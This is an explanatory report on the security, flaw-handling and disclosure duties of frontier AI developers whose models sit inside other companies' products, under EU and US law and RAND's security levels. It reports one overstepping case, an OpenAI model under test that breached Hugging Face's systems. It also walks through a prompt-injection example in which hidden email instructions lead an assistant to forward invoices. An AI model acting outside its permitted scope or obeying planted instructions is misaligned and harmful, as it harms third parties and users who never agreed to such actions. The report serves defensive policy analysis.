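# Security and disclosure duties of frontier AI developers whose models run inside other companies' products

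## How one model comes to sit inside many products

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call them frontier developers, though each law defines the group differently. People often use these models through products that other companies make, such as a mail program, a code editor or a bank's help desk. These other companies are called integrators, or "downstream providers" in EU law. An integrator writes the software around the model, but it did not train the model and usually cannot inspect its internal workings.

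A developer in this position has security duties, to keep the model and its service safe from attackers, and disclosure duties, to tell the right people when something is wrong. Some of these duties are set by law, some are voluntary promises by companies, and some are only proposals.

Ordinary software is similar in that one faulty component can turn up in thousands of programs. But a company that builds a software library into its product ships a copy, which stays the same until somebody updates it. A company that rents a model calls a running service, which someone else can alter between one request and the next.

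### One request and the parties who handle it

For example, when a user of an e-mail assistant opens a long thread and presses "draft a reply", the integrator's server assembles a prompt from the thread, the user's request and some standing instructions that the user never sees (be polite, do not promise refunds). It sends the prompt to a cloud host, a company that runs the developer's model on its own servers and sells access to it. The model produces a reply, the host sends it back, and the integrator may filter or reformat the text before the user reads it.

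The user sees a draft under the integrator's brand and may not know whose model wrote it. The integrator sees the whole exchange but not the model's inner workings. It also makes most of the product choices: the standing instructions, which mailboxes the assistant can read, whether it may send mail or only draft it, and which model to call. The developer shaped the model's behaviour in training, and on this route it may see none of the exchange.

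According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page in the manual for Amazon's hosting service Bedrock, Amazon keeps one account per developer in each region where Bedrock operates, copies the developer's software into it and runs the model there. The developer cannot enter that account, so it has no access to the logs, prompts or answers. It would therefore depend on others to tell it if, for example, its model started leaking invoices through an e-mail assistant.

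How much the host keeps depends on the model and on a setting the customer controls. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can use Claude Opus 4.8 without Amazon storing anything. For three newer models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), Anthropic requires the host to be able to have people review the traffic. Amazon therefore keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. A customer who has not agreed to this gets an error message instead of an answer. Some customers can qualify for an exemption. None of the text goes to Anthropic.

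Amazon now states on its AWS page that it does not share Bedrock customers' content with model developers. In June 2026 the same page described a mode in which Amazon could keep customers' data and share it with the developer, and certain models required that mode. The security analysts at Securosis objected that Amazon had broken the promise for which regulated firms had chosen Bedrock. Amazon now labels the mode "legacy". What a developer can see through a host therefore depends on contract and configuration, and on Bedrock this changed within about six months.

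### Three supply routes

An integrator can get access to a model in three ways. It can go through a cloud host, call the developer's own interface (its API) directly, or download the model's weights if the developer has published them. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who can read the prompts | Who can change or withdraw the model |
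|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | Developer | Integrator, and the developer within its terms | Developer |
| Cloud host | Host | Integrator, the host where settings allow, the developer only if the host shares | Developer and host |
| Downloaded open weights | Integrator, or a host of its choice | Integrator and any host it rents | Integrator; the developer cannot recall copies |

An integrator that uses open weights has more control over the model but does not receive the developer's fixes automatically. A developer that discovers a serious flaw can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it and may not know who is running the old one.

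When a developer sells its model through a host, the host bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation, gives the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through hosts as 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. On Amazon's platform at least, Anthropic cannot read what these customers' products send to its model. The prospectus describes the hosts as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", an awkward mix of roles for companies that would have to work together on a security problem.

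A single model usually reaches users by several routes at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws, notes that people use Claude through Anthropic's website and API, and inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a problem, the developer needs to know the model's name, its version and the access route.

### Terms for what goes wrong

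Longpre and colleagues define a flaw, their broadest term, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. They define an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

Their table is less helpful on "vulnerability", which it defines in the same words as "hazard", as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers use the second. The form they built has a more useful test, which classifies a flaw as a vulnerability if someone with bad intent could use it.

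If the e-mail assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail, it has a flaw. The flaw is also a vulnerability because an outsider can exploit it, for example by sending a message with an invisible instruction to forward the last ten invoices. If the assistant prepares the forwarding message but the user happens to delete it, the result is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the assistant sends the invoices, the result is an incident. An assistant that occasionally promises refunds nobody authorised also has a flaw, though an attacker may have no use for it.

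Two further terms come from ordinary software security. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability first to those who can fix it, and to the public only after a fix or an agreed delay. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product, so everyone who must patch that product can be sure they mean the same problem.

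The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, reserves the term "incident reporting" for formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). It would leave near misses and other weak signals mostly to voluntary exchange, arguing that broad mandatory triggers would make serious reports harder to notice and discourage firms from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would have to file the reports. They therefore have an interest in narrow triggers, though the Forum may still be right that broad ones would obscure serious reports.

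### Six kinds of trouble

Theft of the weights is the hardest security failure to undo. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy, and the developer's filters, account bans and monitoring no longer apply to it. Theft also harms integrators indirectly, because a thief can spend unlimited time looking for inputs that break the stolen model, and those inputs may then work against every product built on the same model. Every location where a host stores a copy of the weights therefore needs protection.

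An attacker might prefer to alter the model rather than steal it. Tampering can reach the training data ("data poisoning"), the weights or the software that serves the model to customers. Integrators see only the model's answers, so a small, well-chosen change, such as one that makes the model write insecure code for a particular bank, could go unnoticed for a long time. An accident at Anthropic in 2025 gives some idea of how widely a fault in the serving software can spread. A routing error affected 16% of the traffic to its Sonnet 4 model at its worst and roughly 30% of the active users of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for running open-weight models on one's own hardware.

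Customer data can also leak from any party that stores it. An e-mail assistant's prompts consist largely of other people's mail, which may be kept in the integrator's logs, the host's 30-day store or, on the direct route, the developer's records. A break-in at a developer could therefore expose the correspondence of people who have no account there and don't know that it handled their mail. If a Bedrock customer lets Amazon spread requests across regions, the storage location can vary, because Amazon keeps any text it retains in the region that processed it.

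A model with a behavioural flaw responds badly to certain inputs even if nobody has broken into it, and every product that contains the model inherits the weakness, apart from whatever the integrator's own filters catch. Longpre and colleagues use the term "universal flaws" for those that affect many systems, sometimes across rival developers. In June 2026 the US government became concerned about a possible way round the safeguards in Claude Fable 5, an issue Anthropic called narrow. The safeguards were there to limit the model's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

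Customers also lost access during the same episode. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order on 12 June barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including integrators whose products had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It had no reliable way to check who was logging in from where, according to TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's chief executive. Access returned after about two and a half weeks, though one of the models remained limited to a few approved organisations.

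Developers also retire models routinely. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 would stop working in its API on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI does not reroute requests to a newer model, so a product that still calls an old one gets an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) stop working the same day. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

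Commercial relations can also deteriorate. In August OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the editor Cursor, that it intended to stop supplying the product with models, and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI let that date pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, now named Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

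Unannounced changes may be worse for an integrator than a shutdown, because nothing visibly fails. Panin recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes around the model: a lower default for how long it reasons, a bug that threw away earlier reasoning after idle sessions, and an instruction to be brief that made its code worse. He also cites an experiment in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent identical prompts to GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, because the later version added formatting that would hardly have bothered a human reader but would have broken a program that expected bare code.

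The sixth case is a model that acts outside its permitted scope. This matters more as integrators let models take actions, because an assistant that can send mail, run code or log in to other systems can do things that neither the user nor the integrator asked for. The victim may have no contract with the integrator, the host or the developer, and no reason to expect a warning. Developers can cause such harm even before a model reaches a product. For example, an OpenAI model under test breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (TechRadar also mentions this).

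### How many firms depend on how few developers

The best regular figures on concentration come from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 43.8% of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. The data cover more than 70,000 US firms, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, but these are all Ramp customers and may not resemble US businesses as a whole. The percentages also include firms that pay for staff chat subscriptions, so they are higher than the share of firms that have built a model into something they sell.

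Open-weight models have so far done little to reduce reliance on closed ones. Ramp estimates that 6.4% of the firms that spend on AI use open models. It thinks the true share is lower, because its count includes payments to routing services that also sell access to closed models. The estimate could also be too low, because it would miss firms that download weights and run them on their own machines without paying a routing service.

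Anthropic's prospectus shows that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of that money pays for programming tools that a firm's own engineers use, so these figures are also an imperfect count of integrators.

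*Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) found, using an older counting method, that 16% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, twice the share of a year before. These businesses may still be unable to replace one vendor with the other if they had to. One of Kharazian's explanations is that different teams prefer different models, in which case a firm depends on both vendors and has no backup.

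ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports a survey of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, which found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow. That figure probably overstates the case, since it comes from a vendor's survey about a hypothetical. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did have overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026, but Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro for *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI is still usually an accelerator and seldom a core part of how an application works. None of these figures measures the effect of losing the model behind a paid product for two and a half weeks, which would be more serious than the nuisance of losing a drafting aid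 for a few hours.

In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act already gives makers of ordinary software substantial duties to their customers and the authorities when something goes wrong. The four corresponding duties for frontier developers are security (protecting the weights, the service and the data that passes through it), flaw handling (receiving reports of flaws and fixing them), downstream notice (warning the integrators whose products use the model), and incident reporting to governments.

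## What the law asks of software vendors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) has the most detailed rules on what a software maker must do when its product turns out to be insecure. Makers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The United States has no comparable law for software in general. It has narrower rules, the widest of which is still unfinished, and a good deal of custom.

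In July 2026 the European Commission published 84 pages of guidance on how it interprets the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably refer to it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### Manufacturers and their products

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product (or pays someone else to develop it) and markets it under its own name. A company that builds a product from bought-in parts is the manufacturer of the whole product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the final guidance. If an integrator sells its e-mail assistant as a phone app, the integrator is the manufacturer, even though another company trained the model that writes the drafts. An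 American company that sells in the EU has the same duties as a European one.

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose intended or foreseeable use involves a data connection to a device or network. A component that a company sells separately also counts. Software qualifies only if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. Phone apps and browser extensions therefore qualify, but a web application that people only open in a browser does not, unless it supports the functions of another product. Cars, aircraft and medical devices fall outside the Act because other EU laws cover their security.

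Software on the manufacturer's own servers can come under the Act as part of a product. For example, a company that sells smart-home devices is also responsible for the cloud service that owners use to control them remotely. The Act calls this "remote data processing", and much of the uncertainty about AI models comes from that term.

### Reporting since September 2026

A manufacturer must file a report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update, has affected the product's security. According to the European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is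 available, which may be long after the attack. For a severe incident, it is due within a month.

The reporting period starts once an initial assessment has established, with reasonable certainty, that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in the manufacturer's own product or that an incident has compromised the product. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's reading of the guidance, cites two counter-examples from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Published attack code does not start the reporting period if nobody has observed an attack. Ransomware at a customer's site is not automatically a severe incident if it cannot affect the security of the product.

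Manufacturers have some influence over their own deadline, because a slow investigation would postpone the moment of certainty. Under the guidance, they should assess suspicious signals without delay, but this may be hard to enforce. When the EU's reporting platform opened in September, it had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer has to prove that time from its own records.

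The manufacturer sends its report to the computer emergency team of the country where it has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes the report on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. In exceptional cases it may hold the report back on security grounds, presumably because each extra recipient could leak details of an unfixed vulnerability.

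The manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, what happened and what they can do to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may inform users itself.

These reporting duties cover products that were already on the market when the duties began, and they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. The Act's provisions on fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, apply only from December 2027, so the reporting duty appears to lack the Act's main penalty for its first fifteen months.

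### Security and repairs from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer will have to assess a product's security risks before selling it and keep the assessment up to date. It may not sell the product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the default settings must be secure. It cannot justify leaving a risk in place by citing its own risk tolerance or the cost of removing the risk. For example, according to SCHUTZWERK, a manual that tells customers to use a device "in trusted networks only" does not make up for a control interface without a login.

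The manufacturer will also need a system for handling vulnerabilities after release. It must keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for free. It must also publish a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, provide an address where outsiders can report problems, and publish information about each vulnerability once a fix is available.

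These duties last for a support period, which must normally be five years or longer. If customers will probably stop using a product sooner, for example after three years, the support period can be that short too. A manufacturer may stop fixing an old version earlier if its users can move to the newest one free of charge and without additional costs. Frontier developers support their models for much less time. OpenAI, for example, scheduled GPT-5's removal from its API for sixteen months after its release. If the Act's rule applied, the move from GPT-5 mini to its more expensive replacement would also be hard to describe as free of additional costs.

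A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised technical standard can presume that its product complies with the Act. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not recognised one for any type of product, so manufacturers do not yet have everything they need to prepare.

### Components and the lesson of Log4Shell

Most programs contain code that their makers did not write, and the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over such components. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list some ways to do this. A manufacturer can check that a component carries the EU's conformity mark, gets regular security updates and has no vulnerabilities listed in public databases, or it can run extra tests. After release, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including these components. If it finds one in a component, it must inform whoever makes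 or maintains the component, fix the problem and, where applicable, share the fix.

Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, is a good test of these rules. It was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. When a program logged certain text, Log4j treated it as an instruction to contact an address in the text, and could load code from there. Programs routinely log what outsiders type, such as a user name or a chat message, so an attacker could take over a server by sending it one line of text.

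An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the problem on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation that maintains Log4j. Attack code appeared publicly on 9 December, and Apache announced a corrected version within about a day. The correction was incomplete, and Apache had to release several more that month. Meanwhile, many companies were still trying to find out whether they used Log4j, because it had often come into their products through another library.

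If the whole Act had been in force, due diligence would probably not have helped a company selling a backup program that contained Log4j. Log4j was popular and well maintained, and its flaw had been in the code unnoticed since 2013, so no database listed it. A list of components would have been more useful on 10 December, but the Act only requires the list to cover top-level components, which are the ones the company itself chose. The list could therefore miss a copy of Log4j inside another library.

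Under SCHUTZWERK's test, the company would have had to report within 24 hours if the vulnerable code was in its product, an attacker could reach it there and someone was actually exploiting it there. The appearance of attack code alone would not have triggered this duty. If attackers were exploiting the flaw only in other companies' programs, reporting would have been voluntary, though the company would still have had to fix its own program. It would not have had to tell Apache, because the final guidance doesn't require manufacturers to report a vulnerability to a maintainer who already knows about it. But a manufacturer that had discovered the flaw in November, as Alibaba's engineer did, would have had to tell Apache.

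Apache would have had few duties. It gives Log4j away and earns nothing from it, so it does not count as a manufacturer. It would have been an "open-source software steward", a category with lighter duties and no fines. Each company that used Log4j would have been responsible for its own products.

Apache also would not have had to find and warn all those companies, and it could not have, because it does not know who has downloaded the library. A frontier developer, by contrast, has an account and a billing address for every customer of its own interface, and a cloud host has the same for the rest. The practical reason for not requiring open-source maintainers to warn users therefore does not apply to a company that rents out a model. A company that sells a component commercially is a manufacturer under the Act, and its duty to inform users presumably extends to the companies that build the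 component into their products.

### Whether the Act reaches AI models

The July guidance did not settle how the Cyber Resilience Act relates to the EU's AI Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission has indicated only that future guidance may address this. So the general rules have to determine how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to a model, and the result depends on how the model reaches its users.

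#### A model offered only as an online service

A model that customers can reach only through a website or an API is probably not a product under the Act. The Commission's final guidance distinguishes software that users run themselves from software that runs elsewhere and that they only access. This was less clear earlier in 2026. In February, the law firm DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still described the line between a digital product and an online service as one of the tricky points, and the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) mentioned "remote access" alongside downloading as a way of making software available.

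Online services fall under a separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which sets security and incident-reporting duties for cloud providers of medium size and above. The recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act list software as a service among the things NIS 2 covers, and a rented model appears to fit that description. But NIS 2 deals with the provider's security and incidents that disrupt its service. It has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties to report an exploited vulnerability in a product within 24 hours and to provide free fixes for five years.

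#### A model that a product needs in order to work

Frontier developers also publish apps of their own, and here the Act probably does apply. A chatbot's phone app is a product, the developer is its manufacturer, and the app is useless without the model on the developer's servers. The Act treats software as remote data processing, and so as part of the product, if

- it processes data at a distance,
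- the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and
- the manufacturer designed and developed it, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

The model behind a developer's own app seems to meet all these conditions. The recitals give a very similar example, a mobile app that depends on an API or database its manufacturer also provides.

The result is different for an integrator whose installed e-mail app calls the same model. The app needs the model to draft replies, but the integrator did not develop the model. In the March draft, the European Commission took "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" to mean software that a supplier builds solely for one manufacturer and to its specifications, and that the manufacturer owns. Licensing a standard service, even a slightly modified one, is not enough. This suggests that even a model fine-tuned on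 the integrator's data would usually remain the developer's. According to SCHUTZWERK, which applies the three conditions similarly to a standard storage service, the final guidance keeps them.

The integrator must therefore treat the rented model much like a component. It has to consider what could go wrong if the model fails or misbehaves, build protections into its own app and check the supplier's security. The draft suggests writing security guarantees into the contract and encourages manufacturers to make sure their cloud suppliers tell them about changes. Such notice would help an integrator whose program depends on the exact format of the model's answers, but the draft leaves the integrator to arrange it. The Act does not require the developer to tell the integrator anything unless the developer is itself a manufacturer and the integrator counts as one of its users.

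The Act can thus apply to a model in one product but not in another. Suppose attackers find a hidden instruction that makes the model reveal private data, and use it against people who have the developer's own phone app. The developer would probably have to report this within 24 hours. If the attackers used the instruction only against the integrator's app, the integrator would have to report it, although it cannot inspect the model and may not understand what happened. If the integrator's assistant runs only in a browser, the Act might not require anyone to report the attack.

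#### Downloaded open weights

Open-weight models raise the hardest questions, starting with whether a file of weights is software. The Act defines software as computer code, which the March draft explains as source code or machine code. Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its computations, so they may not fit that definition. But the draft treats a printer's driver as part of the printer because the printer cannot work without it. By the same reasoning, weights inside a finished product would be part of that product. The status of weights that a developer publishes separately is much less certain.

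If weights count as software, the developer's duties depend on the licence and on how the developer makes money. The Act has special rules for free and open-source software, but only if the source code is public and the licence lets everyone use, change and redistribute it freely. Some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what, so developers with those licences could not rely on the special rules. If such a developer published the weights as part of its business, it might have the full duties of a manufacturer, including five years of security updates, even if it charged nothing. For models with a fully permissive licence, it is still unclear whether the "source code" would be only the weights, or also the training program or the training data.

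Many developers give weights away and also sell access to hosted models. Under the guidance, as Orrick describes it, such a developer could be either a manufacturer or only a steward of the free weights. Free software counts as on the market if its maker uses it to monetise other products or services, which would make the developer a manufacturer. But a free "community version" of a paid product does not count as on the market, and a company that offers both has only a steward's duties for the free one. Which rule applies would probably depend on how closely the free weights resemble what the developer sells. Hosting the files for download does not by itself make a website responsible for them.

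An integrator that sells an installed product has a simpler position. According to CMS's *AI in every product*, the choice between a commercial API and an open-source model makes little legal difference, and the integrator is responsible for the product either way. Open weights do require more work from the integrator, because it cannot rely on a supplier to correct the model.

#### Which flaws and incidents would count

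Even where the Act covers a model, many of the model's flaws would not be reportable. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An e-mail assistant that invents refunds does not meet this definition, because no attacker is involved. An outsider who plants instructions in an e-mail and steals invoices does fit it. A customer who gets a chatbot to break its safety rules through their own account fits it less well, since they have permission to use the system and are only breaking the terms of use.

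Theft of the weights may also fall outside the Act. To count as severe, an incident must affect the security of a product, and the recitals exclude the security of the manufacturer's network as a whole from the requirements for remote data processing. A developer whose weights were stolen could argue that its app still protects users' data as well as before. An authority could reply that the thief can now use the stolen copy to find attacks that work on the app. Because the Act protects the users of products, it is not well suited to a theft that might mainly harm people who have never used the product.

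### What American law requires

In the United States, a software vendor's legal duties depend more on the vendor than on its software, particularly on whether it is publicly traded or sells to the government.

Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists this among the duties that will remain when newer rules arrive. The disclosure is for investors and need not include technical details that would impede the response. If a flaw exposed the customers of several hundred integrators, it might still not matter to shareholders of a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, and the rule would then not require disclosure.

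The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will go further, but its main duties will not apply until a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then two later targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

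The CIRCIA rule proposed in 2024 would require organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated that it would apply to about 316,000 entities in sixteen sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Large model developers would probably be included, because information technology is one of the sectors and the general test covers companies above the official small-business size. Industry has objected to the proposal's breadth, and the final rule may be narrower.

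CIRCIA covers incidents at the reporting organisation, so it would not require a vendor to report a vulnerability in its product merely because attackers were using it against customers. In a case like Log4Shell, the companies that were broken into would file reports, and the government would have to work out from those reports which software the companies had in common. The European rule covers vulnerabilities in the product itself, so the warning about one should come from the company best placed to fix it.

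#### Selling to the government

The federal government can set conditions for its suppliers without a general law. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must report cyber incidents within 72 hours. From 2022, a broader White House policy required civilian agencies to have software suppliers sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew this policy in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs.

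Two further contracting rules have been in preparation since 2023. One would standardise the security requirements for unclassified federal systems, and the other would make contractors report cyber threats and incidents and share information about them. The government's regulatory agenda projected both for September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). Contract conditions like these can improve a product for all customers if the vendor sells them the same version, but they give private customers no right to a warning.

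#### Voluntary guidance and custom

Much of what Americans expect of a good software vendor is voluntary. In its 2024 Secure by Design pledge, CISA asks companies to publish a disclosure policy, get more of their customers to install security updates and issue CVE entries promptly. CISA does not penalize companies that sign the pledge and fall short. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents, but its use remains voluntary outside the federal civilian agencies.

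During Log4Shell, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to find and repair affected software, but it had no such power over the vendors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies in January 2022 that it might take action against them if they left Log4j unrepaired and exposed consumers' data. An American vendor that neglects a known vulnerability therefore runs a legal risk, but that risk comes from a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which sets no deadline and does not specify who must be warned.

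The table separates law from custom for an ordinary program that users install. Contracts can add to any of these duties.

| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Report an exploited vulnerability to the government | Law since September 2026 | Custom |
| Report a serious security incident to the government | Law since September 2026 | Law for some suppliers and sectors; wider CIRCIA duty pending |
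| Warn users about an exploited vulnerability | Law since September 2026 | Mostly custom; state laws require notice when personal data leaks |
| Publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities | Law from December 2027 | Custom |
| Provide free security updates for a set period | Law from December 2027 | Custom |
| Tell the maintainer about a vulnerability in a component | Law from December 2027 | Custom |
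| Issue a CVE entry | Custom, though from December 2027 the vendor must publish information about fixed vulnerabilities | Custom |

American customers may still get some benefit from the European rules. A vendor that sells the same program in Europe and the United States has to repair it for its European users, and would have little reason to withhold the update from its American ones. The European Act probably does not cover a developer that offers its model only through an API, so neither the European nor the American customers of such a developer can count on the Act to get them repairs.

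## Security standards for frontier developers

A security standard sets out which assets a company must protect, what kind of attacker to expect, which measures to take and how to show that they are in place. For frontier developers, the asset has mostly been the model weights, so most of these standards aim to protect the public from a stolen model. Integrators benefit when the same measures also make the developer's service harder to break into, but a developer can fully meet such a standard and still lose an integrator's data.

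### RAND's five security levels

The idea of grading developers by the attackers they can withstand comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It then estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each method, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

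| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reported bugs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
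| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

By definition, a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system can only "plausibly" be claimed to do so. RAND thought that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of detailed requirements for that level, though their existence does not show that anyone can meet them.

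The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker and others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

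RAND says its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and many security teams could reach the same result by other means. The levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the method to research ideas, because an employee can give away a valuable training technique in a short conversation, without copying a file.

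The security level a developer reaches also depends on its cloud hosts. One badly protected copy of the weights can defeat otherwise thorough security, and selling through hosts creates more copies. On Bedrock, for example, the developer has to rely on Amazon to protect those copies. From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer.

#### What developers claim

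Outsiders can learn little about which security level a developer meets. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' laptops. If so, those developers fall short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

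Developers sometimes say which attackers their security is designed to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections for its model Claude Opus 4 designed to stop attackers up to organised criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This is close to RAND's SL3, though SL3 includes insiders. An integrator can ask the developer about such a statement, but it is the developer's own account of its security, and this one is now more than a year old.

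### The EU's duty of adequate protection

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the main binding rule. It requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers have had this duty since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

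The Act does not define "adequate". A developer can use the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), to show that it complies. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it. A developer that has not signed must show by other means that its protection is adequate.

Signatories must first set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers their measures should stop. It must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do soon. The minimum is therefore similar to RAND's SL3. A developer whose model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service should presumably add states to the list, but the Code leaves that judgement to the developer.

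An appendix then lists measures, including:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- strong encryption of weights in storage and in transit, and decryption only into temporary memory
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs may access the weights
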